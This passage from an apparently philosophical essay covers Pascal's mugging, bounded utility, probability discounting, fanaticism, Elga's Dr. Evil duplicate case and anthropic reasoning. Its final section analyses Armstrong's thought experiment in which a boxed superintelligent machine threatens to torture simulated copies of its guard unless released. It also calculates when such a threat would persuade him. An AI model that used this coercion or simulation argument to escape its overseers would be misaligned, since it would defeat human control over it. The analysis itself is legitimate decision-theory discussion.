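| Unadjusted harm | Counted harm | Expected loss if p × d is 10⁻¹⁴ | Expected loss if p × d is 10⁻⁶ |
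|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 999,001 | 0.00000001 | just under 1 |
| 10⁹ | 500,000,000 | 0.000005 | 500 |
| 10¹² | 999,000,999 | 0.00001 | 999 |
| 10¹⁵ | 999,999,000 | 0.00001 | 1,000 |

The last column shows that bounded utility doesn't protect you from threats in general. With this limit, a threat can succeed once p × d exceeds one in a billion. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the man on television is honest should still send him the money if the threatened harm is much over a million units. That may be the right result, since it isn't obviously sensible to refuse to pay five dollars to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand years of torture.

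The second column shows the drawback of the bound. Increasing the harm from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ units adds less than a million units of counted harm, slightly less than the first million units of unadjusted harm added. At the earlier conversion rate, this is an increase from about 2.7 million years of torment to about 2.7 billion, yet the difference hardly counts.

This leads to strange choices when the threat is real. Suppose you must choose between a certain punishment of 10¹² units and a gamble that gives you a 0.2% chance of going free and a 99.8% chance of 10¹⁵ units. The certain punishment counts as about 999 million units and the gamble as about 998 million, so the formula favors the gamble. You would almost certainly suffer a thousand times longer in return for a very small chance of escape. With a higher bound, this problem arises only for longer punishments, but less probable threats can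 also succeed.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another response ignores the threat because it is so unlikely, without changing how the harm is valued. You choose a threshold, treat any probability below it as zero, and maximise expected utility using the remaining probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying within the next day, though mortality tables put his chance of it at about that level. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that in cases like Pascal's mugging, people who maximise expected utility would needlessly impoverish themselves.

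It is hard to say where the threshold should be. Hanania, in *Pascal's Wager as Spiritual Extortion*, suggests ignoring probabilities of 1 in 300,000. You could then ignore the man on television, but by the same rule you wouldn't bother with a seat belt on a short drive, since the chance of a fatal crash is even smaller. A threshold of one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) avoids this problem, but you could no longer ignore the threat from the kitchen, because 10⁻¹⁴ is ten times larger. A threshold also doesn't help with a claim that you find merely improbable. Hanania gives Christianity about a 2% chance of being true, so he concludes that his rule doesn't dispose of Pascal's original wager.

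A worse problem arises when small risks add up. Suppose that your threshold is slightly above one in 10 million, and that over a very long life you receive 10 million threats. They are independent, and each has a one-in-10-million chance of being real. You ignore every one of them. The chance that they are all empty is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.37,

so there is a 63% chance that at least one is real. You have treated each threat as if it had no chance of being carried out, and you should nevertheless expect to be punished.

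Someone who ignores small probabilities can reply that you should apply the threshold to your whole policy instead of to each threat. The combined risk is 63%, far above the threshold, so you should adopt a policy of paying. But the threats arrive one at a time, and when you reach the last one, your only remaining choice involves a risk of one in 10 million. If you apply the threshold to that choice, you will refuse to pay. If you instead stick to the policy, you have to say which past and future risks to group together, and your answer could decide whether you pay.

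The philosopher Petra Kosonen, in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024), argues that people who ignore small probabilities can also be exploited. The reason is that they violate a principle called independence, which says roughly that if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when you have only some chance of facing that choice. An invented example shows how this can cost you money:

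1. Your threshold is one in 10 million. Tomorrow there is a 99% chance that the police will arrest the man on television, which would end the matter. If they don't, you will face a one-in-a-million risk of an immense punishment unless you pay him five dollars.
2. Seen from today, the risk of refusing is 1% of one in a million, or one in 100 million. You treat that as zero, so you think it would be a waste to pay him tomorrow. A lawyer offers you, for one cent, a contract that forbids you to pay, and you sign.
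3. The police fail to arrest him. The risk is now one in a million, which is above your threshold, so you give the lawyer a dollar to cancel the contract and then pay the five dollars.

You would have been better off planning to pay from the start. If the police arrest him, you have lost a cent for nothing, and if they don't, you have lost $1.01.

Ignoring small probabilities also requires deciding what counts as one outcome. Say there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the speaker is honest, and he announces that he will pick the length of your punishment at random from 100,000 different numbers of years. Each exact length then has a probability of one in 100 million, so you would ignore them all under a rule that applies to exact outcomes. You could repair the rule by starting from the worst outcome, adding up the probabilities as you move towards better ones, and ignoring only the extreme part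 whose total stays below the threshold. Under the repaired rule, you would take this threat seriously, but the repair doesn't solve the problem of the 10 million separate threats.

A commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* considered a more drastic rule: judging an act by its median outcome, the one you have an even chance of matching or beating. Under this rule, the mugger's threat doesn't affect your decision, but neither does a 49% risk. The commenter noted that you would choose a 51% chance of gaining one unit and a 49% chance of losing 3↑↑↑3 units over a 51% chance of gaining nothing and a 49% chance of gaining 3↑↑↑3 units.

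### A chain of small trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory has some unpleasant result, including any theory that refuses the speaker. Their argument starts with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. The next ticket gives a hundred years and is again slightly less reliable. Each exchange looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 of them, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

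A version for threats starts with a minute and a half of torment, which at the earlier rate is about as bad as losing five dollars:

1. Compare a certain minute and a half of torment with a 99.9% chance of ten times as much. The second seems worse, because it is ten times longer and almost as likely.
2. Compare that with a punishment ten times longer again, at 99.9% of the previous probability. The new one seems worse too.
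3. Carry on in the same way. After about 32,000 steps the probability has fallen to 10⁻¹⁴, and the punishment is a number of minutes with more than 32,000 digits.

If every step makes things worse, and if "worse than" is transitive, then the last prospect is worse than the first. You should therefore accept a minute and a half of certain torment, or give up five dollars, to avoid a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of the final punishment. The argument relies only on comparisons between neighbours in the chain, so it doesn't require multiplying utilities by probabilities.

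You can accept the conclusion, but then your theory is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. It implies that you should give up any certain good, however great, for a tiny chance of a large enough gain, and that you should give in to the simulator's threat. It also has trouble with infinite harms, since a threat of endless punishment seems to outweigh any threat of a finite one.

If you reject one of the steps, your theory is timid. A timid theory of gains will sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. For harms, timidity means accepting a vastly longer punishment in return for a tiny reduction in its probability. Bounded utility has this result. With the formula above and a limit of a billion, the chain holds as far as 10¹² units. At the next step, the counted harm rises by only 0.09%, from about 999.0 million to 999.9 million, while the probability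 falls by 0.1%, so the longer punishment is the better prospect.

A probability threshold breaks the chain at a different point. If you ignore anything less likely than one in 10 million, nothing goes wrong for about 16,000 steps. Then a reduction of 0.1 per cent takes the probability below the threshold, and an almost unimaginable punishment suddenly counts for nothing. This break is more abrupt than the one bounded utility produces, and harder to defend, because the punishment has only become ten times longer and slightly less likely.

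The remaining possibility is to deny that if one option is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third. A reader of Francis's *Paper summary*, a short account of the argument for non-philosophers, pointed to a set of three dice that makes this less silly than it may sound. Suppose the numbers on the dice are years of pain. Each number appears on two faces: die A has 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7. B has a five in nine chance of giving a lower number than A, as does C against B and A against C. Someone who always prefers the option that is more likely to turn out better will therefore prefer B to A, C to B and A to C.

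That person will also refuse to pay the man on television, because refusing turns out better in almost every case. But a person with circular preferences has no best option among the three dice, and would pay a little for each exchange until they were back at the die they started with. The rule that produces these preferences also ignores how much worse one outcome is than another, which is very hard to accept when the outcomes are one year of pain and a billion years.

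### Is it so bad to be fanatical?

If every theory has some ugly consequence, perhaps paying isn't the worst. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that tiny probabilities can always matter if the stakes are high enough. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) defines it as the claim that for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better, and for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

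The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends the view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), partly by arguing that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on things those choices don't affect. Suppose the total goodness of the universe has an upper limit, and further good counts for less the closer the universe is to that limit. Whether you should take a gamble could then depend on how well people lived in the ancient world, even though your choice makes no difference to them. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar complaint about timid theories.

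If there is a limit to how much all the suffering in the universe can count, then a threat against you alone matters less when distant planets are already full of misery, which is absurd. Setting a separate limit for each life avoids this, though your choice would then depend on how much you have already suffered. That is less strange, since your past is at least part of the same life. But it means that a person who has endured centuries of torment has less reason to avoid another century, which many people would also find hard to believe.

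Wilkinson's other argument, which he calls the Indology objection, concerns what you would decide if you knew more. Historians know little about the ancient civilisation of the Indus Valley, so nobody can say how much happiness it contained. Wilkinson shows that if such uncertainty is spread widely enough, it can reverse the verdict of someone who rejects fanaticism. Translated into threats, the argument goes as follows:

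1. You reject fanaticism, and prefer to refuse the speaker and run a tiny risk of an enormous harm. You would have the same preference whatever you learned about the other harms and benefits that you are uncertain about.
2. You don't yet know what those other harms and benefits are. When you add them to both options, refusing can give you a higher chance than paying of ending up at least as badly off as any level you care to name.
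3. An option that is worse in that sense, at every level, must surely be the worse option. So you should pay now.
4. You also know that if you found out the facts, you would refuse, whatever the facts were.

It seems irrational to hold a view that you know you would abandon once you learned more, whatever you learned. If you accept fanaticism, you can avoid this particular conflict by preferring to pay both before and after learning more.

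Russell finds neither argument persuasive as it stands, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism itself. The Indology objection relies on the principle that if you would prefer an option whatever you learned, you should prefer it now. Suppose you must choose between two sealed envelopes. Each contains a period of torment, drawn independently, that lasts 2 years with probability 1/2, 4 years with probability 1/4, 8 years with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected length is infinite, since each possibility adds one year to it. If you open the first envelope, you will find some finite number, and if you judge by expected length, you will prefer it to the sealed one. You know this in advance, so by the principle you should prefer the first envelope now. But by the same reasoning you should prefer the second to the first, which is a contradiction.

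Russell adds that the arguments can be rescued if the principles apply only to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, which excludes the envelopes. A threat of exactly 10¹⁵ years seems to be such a gamble. Your actual situation is less clearly one, because a speaker who might be a simulator might also be lying about the length, and unless you assume some limit on what he could do, you have infinitely many possible punishments to consider. The restricted arguments therefore give fanaticism good support in simple examples but much weaker support in the case that made people worry about it.

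Even a convincing argument that gains have a limit wouldn't show that harms do, since logic doesn't require the two to be alike. You might think that extra years of happiness matter less and less once you have had a great many, but that each further year of agony is as bad as the first. Your utility would then have an upper limit but no lower one. The man on television promises happiness to those who pay and threatens pain to those who don't, so you could ignore his promise and still give in to his threat.

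Fanaticism alone doesn't require you to send the man on television money, since paying must still make the disaster less likely. There may also be better uses for the money. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, a blog post that firmly rejects ignoring low probabilities, still turns down Pascal's wager because joining a major religion probably isn't the best way to pursue infinite value. It turns down the mugger for similar reasons. A fanatic who accepts this reasoning has to compare paying the man with everything else that might reduce the chance of an immense punishment, including paying any rival who makes the same threat.

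## Dr. Evil and the duplicate who will be tortured

The philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes a man who, unlike the listener in the kitchen, has no doubts about the threat but can't tell whether he is the person it is aimed at.

Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, preparing to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force can't reach him, so it tells him in a message that it has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup goes through the motions of shutting down the station and surrendering within ten minutes, the force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the force never sends false or misleading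 messages.

Dr. Evil cares only about himself. If he can be sure he is Dr. Evil, he knows the force is threatening somebody else and he can go ahead with the launch. But if he might be Dup, he might soon be tortured himself.

Dup is a physical copy in a fake room, so the case doesn't depend on whether a computer can contain a conscious person. The force controls his surroundings much as a simulator would. The effect of giving in was hard to estimate for the voice in the kitchen, but surrendering lowers Dup's probability of being tortured from 1 to 0. The only unknown left is the probability that the person reading the message is Dup.

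### What his memories can tell him

Dr. Evil knows that Dup shares his memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind, although those memories seem to give him a good reason to think he is Dr. Evil.

Elga compares him to a man called O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the boot of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he doesn't remember having woken before, but he can't conclude from this that it is 1:00, because he wouldn't remember an earlier waking at 2:00 either.

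You can normally trust your memories, but you may learn something that makes part of them unreliable. Dr. Evil's memories are still good evidence of what happened to Dr. Evil, but no longer evidence that the person who has them is Dr. Evil.

### The indifference principle

So the reader should have some doubt about who he is. Elga's principle says how much. It uses the idea of a centred world, which is a possible world together with a particular person and time in it. An ordinary possible world settles everything that happens, and a centred world also settles which of the people in it is you and what time it is for you. Elga calls two centred worlds similar if they meet two conditions:

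1. They belong to the same possible world, so they differ at most in who you are or what time it is.
2. The two people, at those times, are in states that they could not tell apart from the inside, with the same apparent memories and experiences that feel the same.

The principle is then "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." Dr. Evil reading the message and Dup reading the message meet both conditions, so whoever is reading it should give credence 1/2 to being Dr. Evil and 1/2 to being Dup.

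Without the first condition, you would have to think it just as likely that you are a brain in a vat as that you are an ordinary person, since a brain in a vat could have exactly your experiences. Elga calls that absurd. His principle divides whatever credence you give to a possible world among the people there who might be you. It does not determine how much credence that world should get.

Suppose the voice in the kitchen adds that you are a copy inside his computer. A real person listening to a prank and a simulated person listening to his simulator are in different possible worlds, so the principle doesn't require you to give the two possibilities equal credence just because the voice mentions copies. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a draft paper by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), notes that someone could obey a principle like Elga's and still start out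 absurdly confident that nobody else has exactly the same experiences.

### Al, the coin and the coma

Elga argues for 1/2 with three cases about a man called Al, who knows in each case what the researchers will do.

1. In Duplication, researchers make a duplicate of Al in duplicate surroundings while he sleeps. The next morning both wake in indistinguishable states.
2. In Toss and Duplication, the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They make the duplicate however it lands.
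3. In Coma, they toss the coin and make the duplicate, but let only one person wake. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate stays in a coma. If it lands tails, the duplicate wakes and Al stays in a coma.

The coin in Toss and Duplication has nothing to do with who is who, so Al's credence in being Al should be the same there as in Duplication. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes in Toss and Duplication:

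- (a) His credence in heads should be 10%.
- (b) If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%.
- (c) If he learned only that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, his credence in heads should still be 10%.

Let x be his credence in being Al. By the first two claims, his credence in being Al with the coin heads is 0.1 × x, and his credence in being the duplicate with the coin tails is 0.9 × (1 − x). Claim (c) requires the second of these to be nine times the first:

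0.9 × (1 − x) = 9 × 0.1 × x

So 1 − x equals x, and x is 1/2. (Elga's own algebra is longer but gives the same answer.)

Claim (c) is the controversial one, and Coma is meant to support it. Whoever wakes in Coma has exactly the information that (c) describes. Elga says this person has learned nothing about the coin, because he knew the night before that somebody would wake up feeling just like this. His credence in heads should therefore stay at 10%.

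If he trusted his memories instead, he would conclude that he was Al and therefore that the coin had landed heads. But Al could have predicted the night before that whoever woke would conclude this, however the coin landed. The conclusion would be wrong nine times out of ten, because the person who woke would be the duplicate.

### Whether the argument is circular

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that claim (c) assumes what Elga is trying to prove. They say that Al does learn something relevant when he wakes in Coma. The night before, he was sure that he was Al, and now he is unsure. He knows that whether he is Al depends entirely on the coin. If he had some reason to think he was probably Al, waking up should make him think the coin probably landed heads.

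Their formula gives these results for the 10% coin:

| Al's credence in being Al in Toss and Duplication | His credence in heads on waking in Coma |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% |

Only a starting credence of 50% leaves Al's credence in heads at 10%. All the other rows are also consistent with the laws of probability, so those laws don't require him to start at 50%.

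Elga replied, in an email that Azhar and colleagues report, that he could assume claim (c) without defending it, as long as it is plausible on its own. They agree this would remove the circularity, but they don't find the claim plausible on its own.

They are right about the mathematics, but Coma makes it easier to see what a different answer implies. A man in Toss and Duplication who is 99% sure that he is Al must accept that, in Coma, whoever wakes should be 92% confident of heads, although everyone knew beforehand that the coin had a 90% chance of landing tails. Many people will find this harder to accept than the claim that a man is probably who he remembers being. That doesn't prove the answer wrong, since someone could accept the implication.

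Azhar and colleagues still think the principle is reasonable as a default for someone with no reason to favour either possibility. They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans.

In *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024), the philosopher David Builes gives another argument for a version of the principle. Suppose Dr. Evil is 90% sure that he is Dr. Evil. Dup has the same evidence and reasons the same way, so he is also 90% sure that he is Dr. Evil. Each thinks the other is probably the one facing torture, even though neither knows anything the other doesn't. If each were 50% sure, they would agree that they are equally likely to face torture.

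### Risk and uncertainty

A different objection is that the reader shouldn't have an exact credence at all. Brian Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has such a reason for assigning an exact probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that the reader's question about who he is resembles the question about the attack, and that Elga, by treating it like roulette, turns ignorance into a precise guide to action.

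Weatherson represents uncertainty with a range of credences, so treating Dr. Evil and Dup alike requires only giving both the same range, such as 0.4 to 0.6 or even 0 to 1.

Weatherson answers the argument from Coma with a story about a horse race. Jane knows that Mack rolled a fair die and bet on the horse with that number in a six-horse race, but she knows nothing about the horses. Her credence that the die showed 2 is 1/6. Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won. This means the die showed 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and she has no idea how likely that was, so she becomes uncertain about the die as well. In the same way, Al's precise credence in heads can turn into a range when he wakes in Coma and learns that the coin decided who he is. Al has no reason to raise or lower his credence, but Weatherson denies that this gives him a reason to leave it where it was.

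This seems a good answer to the derivation. It is a weaker objection to the principle itself, because someone who prefers ranges still has to choose one. Builes asks why the range should be one pair of numbers instead of another, and suggests that 0 to 1 may be the least arbitrary choice. Oddly, though, on the usual way of comparing ranges, a person with that range isn't more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that he is in a particular one of two identical rooms.

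Weatherson also considers a woman, Morgan, who has infinitely many duplicates, each with a serial number. If she gives every number the same credence, that credence has to be zero. Those zeros add up to zero, yet she is certain that she has some number. Builes thinks we could accept this result or restrict the principle to finitely many candidates. The restricted principle still applies to Dr. Evil and Dup.

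### When surrender is the better choice

Let D be the harm of the torture and c the value to Dr. Evil of carrying out his plan. The losses are:

| | You are Dr. Evil | You are Dup |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | c | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | D |

Dup loses nothing by surrendering, since he has no real bomb. Surrender therefore has the higher expected utility when

P(duplicate) × D > P(original) × c.

With a probability of 1/2 for each, the reader should surrender if the torture is even slightly worse than giving up the plan.

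If the torture is much worse than losing the plan, the exact credence hardly matters. If it is 1,000 times as bad, for example, the reader of the message should surrender unless he is more than 99.9% sure that he is Dr. Evil.

This limits how much Weatherson's objection helps Dr. Evil. Suppose the reader of the message has a credence in being Dup that ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, losing the plan is a loss of c, and the torture is ten times as bad. The expected loss is at least 4c from refusing and at most 0.6c from surrendering, so the reader should surrender at every credence in the range. A range from 0 to 1 doesn't settle the choice, because the reader should refuse at one end and surrender at the other. Weatherson accepts that ignorance about who you are offers little or no guidance, but the reader still has to act within ten minutes.

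Rejecting the principle outright may not save the plan either. To avoid scepticism, Dogramaci and colleagues examine rules that favour people who aren't deceived about their situation. If your evidence suggested that most people with your evidence were in simulations, a strong indifference principle wouldn't let you accept this and still believe that you weren't in one.

Suppose such a rule gives a deceived person one-tenth the weight of an undeceived one. Dup is wrong about where he is, so the reader's credence in being Dup is 1/11. The torture now has to be ten times as bad as losing the plan to justify surrendering, which doesn't help Dr. Evil much if the force can make it that bad.

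These rules also have strange consequences. Suppose you know that you will see what looks like a red wall when you open your eyes, but there is a tiny chance that it will be a white wall under trick lighting. If the lighting is a trick, you become deceived when you open your eyes, so the rules then give that possibility less weight. You therefore become more confident that the lighting is normal after seeing exactly what you knew you would see. Dogramaci and colleagues leave open whether avoiding scepticism is worth accepting this result.

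Emily Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that there is no rationally compelling way to set credences that are purely about who or where you are. She thinks they just encode a person's practical goals. If so, giving each possibility a probability of 1/2 might amount to caring equally about the two readers of the message. That would be a strange goal for a selfish man, though selfishness alone doesn't tell him which of the two to look after when he can't tell which one he is.

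This discussion concerns what Dr. Evil should do once the message has arrived. The case of a blackmailer who can predict her victim's answer is the place to ask whether he would have done better with a settled policy of refusing threats.

### If the message might be false

Elga stipulates that the force never misleads anyone. Dr. Evil would be in a very different position if the message came from a stranger.

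Let m be the reader's credence that the message is true, now that he has read it. If the message is false, there is no duplicate and he is certainly Dr. Evil. If it is true, there is an even chance that he is Dup. His credence in being Dup is therefore m/2, and his credence in being Dr. Evil is 1 − m/2. Surrender is better when D is more than

(1 − m/2) / (m/2) = 2/m − 1

times as large as c.

| Credence in the message | Probability of being Dup | How many times worse than losing the plan the torture must be |
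|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 199 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | 1,999,999 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 2 trillion | about 2 trillion |

With a credence of one in a million, the threat works only if the torture is about two million times as bad as giving up the plan. If Dr. Evil would put up with one day of torture to save his plan, and every further day is as bad as the first, the force must threaten him with about 5,500 years of torture.

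When the message is this doubtful, Elga's principle only halves the probability, and the rest of the one-in-two-million figure comes from distrust of the sender. Dr. Evil is now in much the same position as the listener in the kitchen, and he can reply in the same ways if the sender threatens more years of torture.

The number of people reading the message may affect his value for m. Two people are reading it if it is true, but only one if it is false. Dogramaci and colleagues describe a rule called self-indication, under which your existence is evidence for possible worlds with more people in them. Under this rule, the extra reader doubles the odds that the message is true. A credence of one in a million based only on the sender's honesty would rise to about two in a million, and the torture would have to be only a million times as bad as losing the plan. One extra reader makes little difference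 here, but the choice of rule could matter much more if a threat involved a great many copies.

### Answering with more brains

Elga concludes that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, but says he isn't entirely comfortable with this. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats. Each brain would have experiences that matched his, and each would be tortured if it ever surrendered. When he read the message, he would then have reason to think he was probably one of these brains, so he ought to refuse.

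With 300 such brains, 302 individuals would be reading the message: Dr. Evil, Dup and the brains. Refusing would carry a 1 in 302 risk of torture, and surrendering a 300 in 302 risk.

The force could have countered this by making thousands of brains that would suffer if they failed to surrender, and Dr. Evil could have replied with millions that would suffer if they surrendered. If the force has n duplicates, Dr. Evil has k brains, and both sides threaten equally bad torture, surrender is better when (n − k) × D is greater than c, where D is how bad the torture is and c is how bad it is to lose the plan. Unless the torture is mild compared with losing the plan, the side with more brains gets its way. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on this kind of "brain race".

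An anonymous referee thought the defence would fail, arguing that Dr. Evil believes in the brains only because he remembers making them, and that if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he made them. Elga gives the same answer he gave about Dup, that the memory reliably records what Dr. Evil did but doesn't show that the person who has it is Dr. Evil.

Dr. Evil would need far fewer brains if he didn't trust the sender. Suppose he thinks the message has a one-in-a-million chance of being true and is certain that he has installed a single brain of his own. Surrendering would then carry about an even chance of torture, compared with about one in three million for refusing.

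## A confined machine that says it has copied its guard

Building thousands of brains, as Dr. Evil's enemies might have to, would be slow and expensive. Copying a program is easy. In 2010 the researcher Stuart Armstrong posted a thought experiment on LessWrong in which the duplicates are software. A machine of superhuman intelligence sits in a sealed computer and can communicate only through a text screen. Its guard, Dave, has refused to let it out. As he is about to leave, the machine makes a final attempt:

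1. If Dave doesn't release it, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each of them for a thousand subjective years.
2. It will start every copy in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, reproduce his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that refuse to release it.
3. It asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

Armstrong also asks readers to consider a Dave who knows, from the way the machine was designed, that it is trustworthy.

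In this wording the copies don't exist yet. A copy would read the same future tense on the same screen, so the wording can't show a reader that he is the original. One reader missed this and decided he was safe because the machine was still waiting for his answer. In other versions the copies are already running. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation* describes a trillion simulated people talking at once to the machine, which promises endless euphoria to those who open the box and threatens the rest with endless torment. The arithmetic is simpler if the copies already exist, so we will assume for now that the machine is honest and has already made them.

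### Harm to the copies and harm to the guard

Dave can dismiss a threat against his copies if he doesn't care about them. If he does care, three million copies suffering for a thousand years each come to three billion years of torment, and he is in much the same position as the mugger's victim. One commenter argued that if the copies matter morally, their wishes matter too, and that if Dave would accept torture to keep a dangerous machine confined, so would every copy of him. This argument doesn't help Dave if he wouldn't accept torture for that purpose.

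The threat is harder to dismiss if Dave might be a copy himself. Under the leverage penalty, the mugger's victim had reason to doubt that millions of people depended on him. The machine can accept that reasoning and tell Dave that he is probably one of the millions of copies.

Suppose N copies of Dave exist, all in his exact situation. His chance of being the original is then 1/(N + 1), so the expected number of copies whose fate he controls as the original is N/(N + 1), which is less than one. Extra copies therefore add almost nothing to the threat against other people, but they make it more likely that Dave himself is a copy.

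### From a tiny credence to a large one

Dave has to judge whether the copies exist and, if they do, whether he is one. If N copies exist, his chance of being one is N/(N + 1) by Elga's principle. Let q be his credence that the copies exist, based on everything except the number of people in his position. Philosophers disagree about whether that number should change his credence.

Under the self-sampling assumption, as Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, defines it, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. A reference class is the group of observers you count yourself among. If Dave's class contains only himself and any copies, each possible world keeps its credence however many observers it holds, and his chance of being a copy is

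q × N / (N + 1).

Under the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were a random selection from all the observers who might exist, given what you know. Worlds then gain weight in proportion to the number of observers like you:

- The world without copies has weight (1 − q) × 1.
- The world with copies has weight q × (N + 1), of which q × N belongs to the copies.
- The two weights add up to qN + 1, so the chance of being a copy is qN / (qN + 1).

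The standard test case for these assumptions is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The Tuesday waking corresponds to a single copy that has an even chance of existing, so q is 1/2 and N is 1. When she wakes, the formulas give a 1/4 chance that it is Tuesday under self-sampling and a 1/3 chance under self-indication. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the same figures.

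Now suppose Dave's q is one in a billion. This figure is invented, and the results calculated from it are illustrative, not published estimates.

| Copies claimed | Self-sampling, class of Dave and his copies | Self-sampling, class that adds 100 billion other humans | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | about 1 in a billion | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| One billion | about 1 in a billion | 49.8% | 50% |
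| One trillion | about 1 in a billion | 98.9% | 99.9% |

Under self-indication, the machine can take Dave from almost sure that he is real to almost sure that he is simulated by naming a larger number. Vice has the machine argue that the guard "must conclude" he is almost certainly simulated. That follows if he already believes the trillion people exist, but if he doubts it, he also needs self-indication or something close to it.

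The middle column shows how easily the protection from self-sampling can fail. If Dave counts himself among all humans, then without copies only one observer in about 100 billion would be in his position. With a million copies, about a million in 100 billion would be, so finding himself in that position is strong evidence that the copies exist. Armstrong notes that self-sampling gives results closer to self-indication as the reference class grows. In this example, though, the evidence can favour the copies by a factor of at most 100 billion, so Dave's credence can rise from one in a billion to at most 99%, however many copies the machine claims.

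### Objections to both assumptions

Dave would therefore like to use the narrow class, but it is hard to say why other people shouldn't count, and this arbitrariness is the main objection to self-sampling. The obvious wider classes have their own problem, because they support the doomsday argument. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that humanity will end after 200 billion people have lived and a 90% chance that it will end after 200 trillion. If your class is all humans, you are a thousand times more likely to be among the first 200 billion if humanity ends early. Learning that you are among them should therefore raise your credence in the early ending from 10% to about 99%, even though you have learned nothing new about wars or diseases.

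Self-indication cancels this shift, because the longer future contains a thousand times as many people and so gets a thousand times the weight. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that anyone who holds a rival view must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

The main objection to self-indication is a case called the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories of the universe, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The evidence is evenly balanced, and a cheap experiment would settle the matter. A philosopher who accepts self-indication tells the physicists not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely to be true. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, calls such results apparently absurd, though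 he thinks it is hard to refute the doomsday argument conclusively without self-indication. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* rejects this objection.

Dave looks like the presumptuous philosopher. He is 99.9% sure that he is one of a trillion copies, though nobody has checked whether the machine could run even one. A defender of self-indication can answer that q should fall as the number of copies rises, because a trillion copies need a million times as much computing power as a million. If q is inversely proportional to N, Dave's chance of being a copy stays at one in 1,000. But like the mugger's victim, he needs q to fall at least that fast for every number the machine might name. Armstrong also points out that self-indication breaks down when the expected number of observers is infinite. If q falls too slowly across all possible numbers of copies, the expected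 number will be infinite.

### Comparing the torture with the cost of release

Let D be the harm of the torture and c the cost of releasing the machine. A causal decision theorist can use the same test as in Dr. Evil's case. Under self-indication the odds of being a copy are qN to 1, so Dave should release the machine when

q × N × D > c.

Under self-sampling with the narrow class, the odds are about q to 1, and N drops out:

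q × D > c.

If q is one in a billion and the machine claims a million copies, then under self-indication the torture has to be 1,000 times as bad as the release. Under self-sampling, it has to be a billion times as bad. If the machine claims a trillion copies, the torture has to be only a thousandth as bad as the release under self-indication.

The loss c could be very large. A guard who cares about other people has to count the harm a hostile machine would do to everyone. A selfish guard counts only the harm to himself, but several commenters pointed out that a machine willing to make this threat might torture him anyway once free.

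Every copy reasons as Dave does, so an argument that persuades one of them persuades them all, including the real guard. Each says yes believing that his answer almost certainly won't free the machine, but the real guard's yes does free it.

Armstrong's 2011 paper looks for the right decision without first settling the probabilities. He supposes that each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Let the price be x pounds. If she adds up the gains from all her wakings, a policy of buying has an expected value of

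½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

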